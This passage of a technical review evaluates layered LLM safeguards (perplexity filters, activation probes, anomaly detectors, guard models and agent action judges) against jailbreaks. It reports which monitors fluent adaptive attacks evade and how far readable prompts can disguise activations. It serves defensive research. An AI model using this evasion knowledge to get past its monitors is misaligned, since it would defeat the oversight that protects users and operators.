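Some detectors compare distances but aren't anomaly detectors. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) scores a prompt by the share of malicious examples among its nearest neighbours in a labelled collection. A prompt unlike anything in that collection can therefore pass if its nearest neighbours happen to be harmless. Labels didn't remove the need for careful calibration. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged less than 0.1% of harmless validation prompts, but for one model, Phi-3.5, the detector flagged 0.5% of harmless text prompts in the test set.

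### Unusual but harmless prompts

An anomaly detector measures only how unusual a prompt's activations are, and many harmless prompts are unusual. A user might write in a language that is rare in the developers' data, or ask about medieval land law. Feng and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of flagging unusual prompts. They trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out jailbreaks and certain other kinds of failure so that they knew these would be unfamiliar. They then added a perplexity score, a Mahalanobis distance based on the guard model's last layer, or both.

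The table gives results for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B. Every threshold allows 1% false positives on familiar conversations. The harmless Swahili conversations are machine translations of safe English ones.

| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Average over seven kinds of failure | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 46.3% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
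| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

Adding the distance raised the share of jailbreaks caught by 18 percentage points, though no one had adapted these jailbreaks to the monitor. It also flagged nearly every Swahili conversation, at a threshold that looked strict on English. A company with Swahili-speaking users could not block every flagged prompt, and sending them all to human reviewers would be little better.

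Some harmful conversations were also too ordinary to catch. Adding the distance raised recall on insecure code only from 0% to 1.8%. When Feng and colleagues plotted a larger guard model's activations in two dimensions, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. The distance helped most with failures far from this line. The researchers suggest that a model's activations may not preserve distinctions that didn't matter in its training, so a conversation that is new to the developers can still produce ordinary activations.

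Adding harmless examples of the unfamiliar kind to the reference data can reduce false alarms. With just 20 Swahili conversations added, the share of Swahili flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. But the benchmark had no harmful Swahili conversations, so it didn't test whether the change made attacks in Swahili easier.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the developers fitted the detector to 1,000 ordinary prompts and then refit it with 100 harmless ones added at (0, 3). The mean of the second number rises to 0.27, and its standard deviation nearly doubles to 0.99. The distance of (0, 3) falls from 6 to 2.8, which is below the old threshold of 3.03. The harmless prompts now pass, but a jailbreak with the same activations would pass too.

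Developers also have to know which unfamiliar prompts to expect. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not carry over to an email assistant or to questions about code, each of which needed its own clean examples. This is manageable for a company that runs a single-purpose assistant. A public chatbot constantly receives new topics and mixtures of languages, so its operator would have to keep checking flagged prompts and adding the harmless ones to the reference data. An attacker could exploit that process by getting enough unusual but harmless-looking prompts accepted as ordinary.

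## One prompt against both monitors: what has been measured

A company that runs a perplexity filter alongside a latent-space monitor hopes each will catch what the other misses. The protection they give together depends on each monitor's miss rate and on whether they tend to miss the same prompts.

### When two monitors miss the same prompt

Suppose two monitors see the same harmful prompts, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares they miss. The share that both miss is

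$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both monitors miss exactly the same prompts. The product $p_1p_2$ is the share of prompts that would get past both monitors if the misses were unrelated, and the other term corrects for the correlation.

If each monitor misses 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts, both miss rates are 0.2 and the formula becomes $0.04 + 0.16\rho$.

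| Correlation | Share that both miss | Prompts that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 136 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 200 |

When the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.6, more than 120 prompts get past both, compared with the 40 expected if the misses were independent.

When the miss rates differ, the correlation can't reach 1, because the prompts that both monitors miss can't outnumber those that the better one misses. With miss rates of 5% and 80%, the highest possible correlation is 0.11, reached when every prompt that passes the better monitor also passes the weaker one. A low correlation may therefore mean only that one monitor is much better than the other.

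If one monitor misses every jailbreak, the correlation between the two monitors' misses is undefined, and the joint miss rate equals the other monitor's miss rate. A perplexity filter comes close to this when prompts are fluent.

The formula describes a fixed set of prompts, but an adaptive attacker can look for prompts that raise both miss rates and the correlation. It also leaves out whether the model gives the harmful answer, which a successful attack requires. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured misses and harmful answers separately for nine safeguards on Llama-3-8B. Most of the attacks were not adapted to the safeguard. A perplexity filter let through every prompt from eight kinds of attack and 62% of prompts with gibberish suffixes. On average, attacks succeeded 23.9% of the time with the filter and 23.7% without it.

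A safeguard can miss many harmful prompts even when few of them get a harmful answer. A text classifier called Prompt Guard missed all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, but the model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of them. Wang and colleagues tested each safeguard alone, so they did not report how often the same prompt got past more than one.

### Seven safeguards and three kinds of overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the most direct test of a perplexity filter and activation probes on the same prompts. The latest version of their paper, from November 2026, covers seven safeguards on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat:

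- a perplexity filter that scores the prompt in windows;
- a "token-anomaly statistic", which also examines only the text;
- a harmfulness probe on a middle layer;
- a harmfulness probe on an early layer;
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks both the prompt and the answer;
- a priming prompt, which adds text that encourages the model to refuse;
- an aggregator, which runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever is more common.

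The researchers set the thresholds to flag 1% of a separate collection of harmless instructions. They then attacked each safeguard using 100 harmful requests, which they call behaviours. The attacker knew the safeguards and wrote fluent prompts. They ran each attack three times from independent starting points, making 300 attempts per safeguard. They counted an attempt as a breach if a prompt got past the safeguard and the model gave a harmful answer.

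Alotaibi and Ahmed measured three ways in which safeguards can fail together. The first, behaviour overlap, is the correlation between the lists of behaviours that succeed when the attacker targets each safeguard separately. The attacker may use different prompts for the same behaviour, so a high overlap doesn't show that any single prompt passes both safeguards. The second, prompt overlap, uses the same prompts for every safeguard, as the joint-miss formula requires. The third is the breach rate of the assembled stack, which neither overlap gives. The researchers measured it by attacking all the safeguards at once.

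### What each safeguard blocked

The table shows the percentage of 100 prompts that each safeguard blocked. The plain prompts are the harmful requests alone, and the suffix prompts are those requests with the same gibberish suffix added to each. In the fluent columns, each safeguard was tested on prompts that the attacker had written against it. The table omits the priming prompt and the aggregator because they don't block prompts.

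| Safeguard | Vicuna, plain | Vicuna, suffix | Vicuna, fluent | Llama-2, plain | Llama-2, suffix | Llama-2, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle-layer probe | 89 | 22 | 0 | 94 | 93 | 49 |
| Early-layer probe | 21 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard model | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

On Vicuna, the perplexity filter and the middle-layer probe complement each other well on plain and suffix prompts, but neither stops any of the fluent prompts written to evade it.

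Attack success rates on Vicuna were similar with and without most of the safeguards. The fluent attack succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model, 72% against the filter and 73% against the middle-layer probe. The aggregator lowered the rate to 65%. Only the guard model made a large difference, lowering it to 3%.

The probe's block rate was much higher on Llama-2, at about half the fluent prompts, but Alotaibi and Ahmed don't count this as a success. In their closer analysis, the 48 prompts it blocked were all for behaviours where the attacker had failed to find any prompt that passed the probe. The unprotected model had given a harmful answer for only one of those behaviours. The probe blocked none of the 52 prompts that the attacker had found to pass it, and a more persistent attacker might have found more.

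### The same 800 prompts

To measure prompt overlap, the researchers collected the final prompts from eight fluent attacks on Vicuna, one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model. They then ran every safeguard on all 800 prompts.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Prompts that got a harmful answer | Correlation with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |
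| Perplexity filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

By these figures, the filter and the middle-layer probe together would have missed 96% of the 800 prompts. The filter blocked none, so all 770 that passed the probe passed both monitors. The pair would have stopped no more harmful answers than the probe alone. About 71% of the prompts met all three conditions for a successful attack, compared with the 73.5% that would have succeeded without either monitor.

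One hundred of these prompts came from an attack on the filter alone. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 68 of them, and the middle-layer probe stopped none of those 68. On Vicuna, an attacker who had targeted only the filter would therefore have got past this probe without extra effort.

The filter and the early-layer probe both let all 800 prompts through, so whether a breach occurred depended only on how the model answered. The two safeguards' breaches therefore have a correlation of 1.000 with each other and with the breaches of the unprotected model, which means the correlation between them doesn't reveal a shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the unprotected model on the same prompts, because without that comparison, two safeguards that block nothing look like two that miss the same attacks.

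On Llama-2, the number of blocked prompts was an even poorer guide to protection. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 prompts, but most would have failed anyway, so results with the probe still had a correlation of 0.965 with results without any safeguard. The token-anomaly statistic, the same text check that blocked seven prompts on Vicuna, blocked only 295. Many of those would have worked, and the correlation fell to 0.520.

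The prompt-overlap results come from only one of the three runs, so they include no measure of variation across repeated attacks.

### Ruling out other reasons for shared failures

The overlap in breached behaviours at first suggested that the safeguards failed together. On Vicuna, correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, with 0.58 for the filter and the middle-layer probe. Given those two safeguards' breach rates of 72% and 73%, the joint-miss formula gives 64% of behaviours breached in both attacks, compared with 53% if the breaches were unrelated.

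Before attributing that difference to the safeguards, the researchers checked how consistent the attack's results were between runs. Three runs on the unprotected model had pairwise correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with an average of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.03, which is well within the variation between runs. The two probes read the same model and had the same training data, yet their correlation, the highest of any pair, was only 0.65.

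For this comparison to work, each attack has to start from independent random choices. In an earlier version of the study, attacks on different safeguards shared random choices. If neither safeguard affected the search, the attacks could find the same prompts, producing a correlation unrelated to the safeguards.

Some behaviours are also easier to get from a model than others, and this alone can produce correlated failures. Suppose attacks succeed against either of two safeguards 90% of the time for half the behaviours and 10% of the time for the other half. Even if the two safeguards fail independently on each behaviour, their failures have a correlation of 0.64 across all the behaviours.

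To estimate how much difficulty contributed to the correlation, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each behaviour's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model. Adjusting for difficulty cut the average correlation on Vicuna from 0.585 to 0.171, and the correlation between the filter and the middle-layer probe from 0.584 to 0.069. A statistical model that gave each behaviour its own difficulty explained 83% of the average correlation, similar to the 71% removed by the adjustment. On Llama-2, where few attacks succeeded, the adjustment removed only 34%.

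The automatic grader was another source of error. When it judged the same response again, its verdict on whether the response was a breach changed 4.7% of the time. The researchers therefore had it judge each response five times and took the majority verdict. Two sets of judgments of identical responses had an average correlation of 0.93, so most of the variation between attacks came from the attacks themselves.

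The grader also refused to judge 240 of about 8,000 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. A second grader judged 167 of those 240 responses to be breaches. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard.

One of the researchers checked 618 responses by hand without seeing the grader's verdicts and marked 494 as breaches, compared with 402 under the automatic labels. Tehabsim and colleagues had found the opposite problem in their stricter manual check. The sample consisted mostly of difficult cases, and the researcher agreed with the grader on 63 of the 80 cases where its five judgments were unanimous. Using the human labels raised attack success rates by up to six points but still left no pair above the level for repeated attacks. The guard model's pairs were far below that level throughout.

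These checks show that the experiment can't establish that the failures shared by the filter and the probe come from anything the two monitors have in common, but they don't show that the monitors fail independently.

### Attacking the whole stack

A prompt has to pass every safeguard to breach the assembled stack. It takes less effort to estimate the breach rate by attacking each safeguard separately and counting the behaviours for which the attacks succeeded against all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of direct attacks on six combinations of safeguards. The table also gives the breach rate for the best single safeguard in each combination.

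| Combination, on Vicuna | Predicted from separate attacks | Attacked directly | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six safeguards, no guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Perplexity filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

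None of the four pairs did better than its better member. The six safeguards together improved on their best member, the aggregator, but by eight points instead of the predicted 18. With the guard model included, the breach rate was so low that the other six could hardly reduce it further.

The researchers did not attack the filter and a probe as a pair, but they did test a stack of six safeguards that included the filter and two probes. For 57% of behaviours, the attacker found a prompt that passed all six.

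Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between predictions and direct attacks to interactions between safeguards, but chance could also explain much of it. The prediction for a pair counts a behaviour only if two separate attacks both succeed, and either can fail by chance. If two attacks on the unprotected model each had a 74% success rate, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on about 67% of behaviours. That is seven points below the rate for one attack, even with no safeguards to interact. The gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points.

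The results also depend on how good the attack is. In the paper's first version, the predicted breach rate from separate attacks on the six-member stack was 19%, but the direct attack never succeeded. The researchers concluded that such predictions were too pessimistic. That version used only one run and set its thresholds on different harmless prompts. The later result is better evidence because it comes from three runs and because a successful attack proves that a way through exists. The direct attack in the first version may have failed to find one.

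On Llama-2, the unprotected model gave harmful answers in 15% of attempts. The seven-member stack had no breaches in 300 attempts. Without the guard model, its breach rate was 6.3%, about the same as the 5.3% for the priming prompt alone.

### The cost to harmless users

The benchmark includes 100 harmless requests that match the harmful ones in topic. Unprotected Vicuna refused 8 of them. The perplexity filter added no refusals, while the middle-layer probe brought the total to 26. Despite these extra refusals, using both monitors would hardly have reduced the success of the fluent attack.

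The full stack refused 83 of the 100 requests, more than the 60 expected from testing each safeguard separately. At least one safeguard had refused each of those 60 when working alone, while none had refused the other 23. The priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model processes, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

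Without any safeguards, Llama-2 refused half the harmless benchmark requests and 88% of the OR-Bench sample. With all seven safeguards, it had no breaches, but it also refused every prompt in both sets, which made the system unusable.

### A different attacker

The guard model's breach rate on Vicuna rose from 3% to 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with a second kind of fluent attacker. This attacker also knew the defences but tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. Most of its success rates were much lower than the first attacker's, as one would expect with so many fewer attempts.

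| Safeguard on Vicuna | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The second attacker did nearly as well against the guard model as against no safeguard. The guard model had evidently detected something typical of the first attacker's prompts. An operator who tested only the first attacker might have kept the guard model and dropped the other safeguards, without learning how much the guard model's performance depended on the attack.

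The filter and the probe made little difference against either attacker. Results from both attackers also led to the same conclusion about behaviour overlap. No pair of safeguards showed a correlation clearly higher than the one between repeated attacks on the unprotected model.

### What the probes were detecting

The middle-layer probe was good at telling plain harmful requests from harmless ones. But it also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.79, so part of its score reflected where a prompt came from.

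This problem was worse for the early-layer probe. Its AUROC was 0.87 for distinguishing the two harmless collections but only 0.64 for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it as largely a topic detector, so its failures are weak evidence about what a better probe would do.

All 300 fluent prompts scored below the middle-layer probe's threshold of −5.2, and the highest score was −10.5. On average, they scored 66 points lower than the plain versions of the same requests. Catching even one of them would have required lowering the threshold, which already blocked too many harmless requests.

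These prompts therefore disguised their activations from the probe, but the test doesn't show whether the activations looked ordinary in other respects.

The stack had no activation anomaly detector, which might have caught some prompts. Despite its name, the token-anomaly statistic reads the text rather than the activations. The study therefore covers only one of the two main types of latent-space monitor and does not test the Mahalanobis and reconstruction scores that other researchers have proposed.

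### How far the results extend

Both models are from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters. Newer models may represent harmful requests differently, and a company may train its probes on far more data. The experiment also used one benchmark, one set of safeguards and single messages instead of conversations. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't claim that their results apply to the largest current models or to companies' private safeguards.

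The perplexity filter result probably generalises best, because it depends mainly on the text. The fluent jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions* also got past a perplexity detector on larger models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, though that audit included no activation monitor. The probe result is harder to generalise, because the probe blocked 0% of fluent prompts on one model and 49% on another of the same size. Much of that difference came from how hard each model was to attack.

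The method also works best on weak safeguards. If a safeguard almost never fails, there are too few failures to tell whether they coincide with another safeguard's. On Llama-2, the three correlations between repeated attacks on the unprotected model ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range to compare with the correlation for any pair of safeguards. The researchers regard measuring overlap between effective safeguards as an open problem.

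### Safeguards for AI agents

Combined safeguards look more promising when nobody is adapting attacks to them. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues tested known jailbreak techniques against complete systems that check both prompts and answers. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. But an operator doesn't know in advance which filter will catch a given attack, and running them all increases false alarms.

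*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) compared five safeguards for AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of them labelled as ones to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns that flagged dangerous commands, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time. Both missed 1.3%, or seven actions. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% under the same assumption, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' misses.

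Yang expresses such results as a number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the safeguards' individual miss rates. For the two judges, $n = \ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$, or about 1.3. Adding the second judge therefore gave about a third of the benefit of an independent layer. Across all pairs of judges, the figure was between 1.2 and 1.4, and for the rules with one judge it was between 1.9 and 2.1. These ranges count an action as missed if a judge only referred it to a human, because the study had no human reviewers to make the final decision.

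Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a DeepSeek model with each of the four original judges gave 1.3 layers, about the same as two judges from one company. A safeguard's own accuracy also didn't show how much it would add. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every combination of three judges already caught the additional actions that mattered.

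The rules and judges work in very different ways, as a perplexity filter and a probe do, so it is encouraging that their misses were nearly independent. But Yang did not establish independence. The statistical tests only loosely ruled out a strong correlation, and on another research team's collection, the misses were about halfway between occurring together and occurring independently.

Yang also compares the judges' correlations with the 0.30 to 0.75 range in the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. That comparison is out of date because the later version has a narrower range and shows that repeated attacks with no safeguards produce similar correlations.

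Low correlation between two safeguards helps little if one of them misses most attacks. On 87 dangerous actions in areas that the rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts, the rules missed 53%, so adding them to a judge would at best have halved the number that got through. No attacker was trying to avoid the rules in these tests, but someone who knew them could write a dangerous action that matched none of the patterns, leaving only the judge to catch it.

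## Does staying readable limit how far activations can be disguised?

On Vicuna, most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's fluent prompts passed both the perplexity filter and the middle-layer probe and still got a harmful answer, so readable prompts with disguised activations exist for at least one model and one probe. The results don't show whether keeping prompts readable makes their activations harder to disguise. If it does, a perplexity filter helps the latent-space monitor even when the filter flags nothing, because attackers have to avoid the strings it would block. Otherwise, the filter only stops gibberish.

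### Whether a prompt exists and whether a search finds it

Whether any prompt meets all three conditions depends only on the model, the filter and the monitor, but finding one also depends on the attacker's search method, budget and luck. In the made-up example below, the attacker has only five possible prompts, and the monitor blocks any that score 5 or more.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Monitor score | Harmful answer |
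|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 600 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 4 | Yes |
| D | 15 | 2 | No |
| E | 15 | 8 | Yes |

With no perplexity filter, the attacker's best prompt is A. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 blocks A, so the best becomes B, which scores 3. With a threshold of 100, the best is C, which scores 4 and still passes the monitor. At a threshold of 20, only D and E pass the filter. D doesn't produce a harmful answer and the monitor blocks E, so the filter and the monitor together stop every attack. Neither would be enough alone, because A, B and C all pass the monitor and E passes the filter.

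In general, let $s^*(T)$ be the lowest monitor score of any prompt that has a perplexity of at most $T$ and gets a harmful answer. Lowering $T$ removes prompts from the list and never adds any, so

$$s^*(20) \;\ge\; s^*(1000) \;\ge\; s^*(\text{no limit}).$$

Requiring prompts to be readable narrows the attacker's choices, so it can't improve the best possible disguise. It doesn't weaken that disguise either if one of the best-disguised prompts is readable.

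Requiring prompts to be readable can help an attacker who can try only a limited number of strings. Suppose one in a million of all strings succeeds, but one in a thousand readable strings does. An attacker who tries 10,000 strings at random will probably find none that work, while one who tries 10,000 readable strings will find about ten. Those ten prompts were also available without the requirement, but they were harder to find.

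Real searches can show such mixed effects. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, found that a probe for high-stakes conversations (not a harmfulness probe) missed many ordinary-language inputs meant to fool it. They then required each input to fit a given scenario, such as finance or medicine. The probe's miss rate against the strongest attacker fell from 85% to 76%, but its miss rates against three weaker attackers rose by 0.4 to 12 percentage points. They suggest that a narrower task may be easier for a weak attacker because there are fewer possibilities to consider. Their requirement concerned topic, not perplexity, and results varied a lot between runs, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much readability matters, if at all.

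### Counting the strings that pass a filter

The definition of perplexity puts a firm limit on how many strings can pass a filter. If a string $x$ of $n$ tokens has a perplexity of at most $T$, then

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log P(x)\right) \le T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(x) \ge T^{-n}.$$

The probabilities of all strings of $n$ tokens add up to 1, so at most $T^n$ strings can each have a probability of at least $T^{-n}$, which is equivalent to a perplexity of $T$ or less. With a single token and a threshold of 20, for example, a token passes only if its probability is at least 1 in 20, so at most 20 tokens can pass.

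For strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound gives these figures.

| Highest perplexity allowed | Greatest possible number of strings |
|---|---|
| No limit | $10^{100}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{60}$ |
| 20 | about $10^{26}$ |

A threshold of 1,000 lets through at most one string in $10^{40}$. The number that pass may be smaller than the bound. If the scoring model always gave equal probability to 20 tokens and none to the rest, exactly $20^{20}$ strings would have a perplexity of 20, which matches the bound for that threshold. If it always gave nearly all the probability to a single token, one string would have almost all the probability and few others would pass.

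The same bound holds for a suffix that follows a fixed request if the filter scores the suffix separately. A filter that averages over the whole prompt is much looser. For example, a prompt might have 80 ordinary tokens, with an average surprisal of 3 nats, followed by a 20-token suffix. At a perplexity threshold of 40, its surprisals can total 100 × ln 40, or 369 nats. The ordinary tokens account for 240 of those, which leaves 129 for the suffix, or about 6.4 per token. The suffix can then have a perplexity of about 630, and the bound on the number of suffixes is $10^{56}$, compared with $10^{32}$ if the filter scored the suffix separately at the same threshold.

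Attackers can also regain the lost freedom by writing longer strings. At a perplexity of 20, the bound on the number of 77-token strings is about $10^{100}$, the same as the number of unrestricted 20-token strings. A filter that limits perplexity but not length therefore leaves attackers as much choice in long readable text as they would have in short gibberish.

Operators can't lower the perplexity threshold to 20, because many harmless prompts score higher. At the thresholds operators can accept, the filter also passes plenty of text that a person would find odd. A deployed filter therefore restricts an attacker less than a requirement to write text that people find readable.

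### Why a large count settles little

Exhaustive search can't establish that no readable prompt succeeds, because a computer checking a billion strings a second would need about three billion years to get through $10^{26}$ of them. A failed search shows only that one method found nothing within its budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore report that they found no successful attack against the full stack on Llama-2 within the stated budget, rather than reporting a success rate of zero.

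A collection of $10^{26}$ strings may not contain a successful one, because we can't tell from the count how many also pass the latent-space monitor and get a harmful answer. Suppose that one string in $10^{30}$ does both, and that the rate is the same for readable strings. Then $10^{60}$ strings would contain about $10^{30}$ successes, while $10^{26}$ strings would probably contain none.

However, readable strings almost certainly differ from the rest, and they could succeed more often or less often. They may succeed far more often, because models learn from readable text and respond to it more sensibly. Or the purpose of every readable prompt that gets a useful harmful answer may be clear enough for a good probe to detect, in which case none would succeed, however many readable strings there are.

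In activation steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs, for example to stop it from refusing. Even if steered activations passed a monitor and led to a harmful answer, that wouldn't settle whether a prompt could do the same. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that with probability 1, no prompt produces the same activations as steering. This is because a model accepts only a countable number of prompts, which can reach only a countable number of points in a continuous space of activations. The proof covers models trained in the usual way from random starting weights, but it doesn't account for the rounding of numbers inside a computer.

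However, a monitor passes any activation that scores below its threshold, not just an exact match, and prompts may be able to reach many of those activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu leave near matches to future work. Their theorem therefore refutes one argument that a successful prompt exists, but it doesn't show that none exists.

In one of their experiments, some prompts got a small Llama model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, as steering did. But these prompts moved the activations further from the steered ones. The model had evidently reached similar behaviour through different internal states, so a probe trained to detect one of them could miss the other.

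### Reasons to expect a cost, and reasons to doubt it

The loss of freedom is one reason to think that readability limits disguise, and the need to convey meaning is another. A model can give a useful harmful answer only if the prompt conveys what the user wants, and a readable prompt has to do this in ordinary language. Most of a probe's training examples are also requests in ordinary language, so a readable attack resembles them more than a string of symbols does. Gibberish can confuse a probe even when nobody has adapted it to that probe, as the reused suffix did on Vicuna.

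The model has to understand the request whether the prompt is readable or gibberish, or it couldn't give the answer the attacker wants. Information about the request must therefore be somewhere in the activations in both cases. Readability may change whether that information appears in a form the probe can detect. But a probe that relies on blunt wording will also miss a mildly worded request in ordinary language, so staying readable doesn't make that probe harder to evade.

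If this is right, how much staying readable limits attackers depends on how good the probe is. A probe that had learned mostly style would be easy to fool in plain English, while a probe that tracked what the prompt asks for would be harder to fool and might push attackers towards strange text that a perplexity filter could catch. Tests with weak probes would then understate how much a filter could add to a strong probe. This is a conjecture, since none of the probes described so far clearly tracks meaning alone.

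Readability may well help an attacker get past an anomaly detector. Developers fit the detector to activations from ordinary text, so a readable prompt starts out closer to what the detector accepts. Gibberish may push activations in many unusual directions at once. In the two-dimensional example, readability might shrink the second number, which only the anomaly detector checks, without changing the first, which relates to harm.

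This is consistent with the rule that a requirement can't improve the best disguise, because the best disguise against an anomaly detector may already be readable. A perplexity filter would then remove only prompts that the detector would have caught. Feng and colleagues found that adding a perplexity score to their guard model raised its recall on jailbreaks by 15 points, but by only 5 when the model already used the Mahalanobis distance. This suggests that the two scores caught many of the same prompts.

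Readable text can still produce unusual activations, as a long, peculiar role-play might. The effect of requiring readability probably differs by monitor. A perplexity filter may add more to a good probe than to an anomaly detector, which already penalises strange text. Together, a probe and an anomaly detector may already put most of the pressure on an attacker that the filter would add.

### What the experiments have measured

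Published attacks have usually dealt with the perplexity filter and the activation monitor separately. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that attackers can evade both probes and anomaly detectors, but its test with real tokens dropped the penalty for high perplexity. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) got readable prompts past a sliding-window perplexity filter, but their main tests included no separate activation monitor. Together, these results don't show that a single prompt can pass both defenses.

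Boreiko and colleagues came closer to measuring how much readability weakens attacks. They ran five attack methods on ten models with and without their bigram filter, adapted each method to the filter, and recorded how much computation each attack used. With the filter, the most successful method's average success rate across the models fell from 89% to 82%, and the other four methods' averages fell by 0 to 4 points. The drop varied between models, and on Llama-2-7B the most successful method's rate fell from 82% to 63%.

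In a few pairings of method and model, success was slightly higher with the filter, such as 5% instead of 3%. The filter can only rule prompts out, so these increases must come from the search or from chance. The filter was lenient, since it passes 99.9% of natural text. Most importantly, the study had no latent-space monitor. It shows that one readability requirement made jailbreaks modestly harder to find, but not whether the requirement also made them easier for a monitor to detect.

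Interpretability researchers have varied readability and measured activations in the same experiment. They search for text that strongly activates one of a model's internal features, to learn what the feature represents. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) repeated one search on 50 features of Gemma 2 2B with four different weights on a penalty for improbable text, to test whether the penalty would help the search avoid dead ends. The search reached lower activations as the penalty increased.

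This is the clearest evidence that readability can restrict control over activations, because the model, the features and the basic search stayed the same. It doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks, because raising one feature as high as possible is a different task from keeping a monitor's score below a threshold while the model still gives a harmful answer. The researchers also deliberately included many hard-to-activate features. Less control may be enough to stay below a monitor's threshold.

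*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar tension between fluency and activation strength across 205 features from two families of models. A language model that wrote prompts without access to the features produced fluent text that activated them weakly, while searches that used the target model's internals produced strong activations but worse text. The researchers then made two improved versions of one of these searches. Each reached higher activations than the original on more than half the features, within the same range of fluency, so the older search method was responsible for part of the apparent tension. They explain that a search can get stuck when no small change improves the text, even though a larger change would.

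Their results also show how far readable text can move activations. For about 95% of features, the original search and both new versions found text that activated the feature more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus. But the researchers accepted any text with an average surprisal between 3 and 9 nats, a perplexity between 20 and about 8,100. On a sample, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of fluency, but a windowed filter with a threshold of 1,000 would block text near the upper end of the range. With a stricter ceiling, the searches might not move activations as far.

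Together, these studies make it likely that requiring readable text makes a search for jailbreaks less effective. They are much weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because better search methods reduced this disadvantage in Graham and colleagues' tests. Better methods had also previously improved the low-perplexity attacks that looked weak to Jain and colleagues in 2023.

### Why fluent and suffix prompts aren't a fair comparison

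In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on both models, the middle-layer probe blocked fewer fluent prompts than prompts with a gibberish suffix. This doesn't establish that readability makes disguise easier, because the two groups of prompts differ in more than fluency. The attacker adapted a separate fluent prompt to the probe for each request but used one unchanged suffix for all requests.

A fair comparison would need all four combinations of text and preparation. The reported block rates cover two of them.

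| | One text reused for every request | Separate text for each request, adapted to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 22% on Vicuna, 93% on Llama-2 | – |
| Readable | – | 0% on Vicuna, 49% on Llama-2 |

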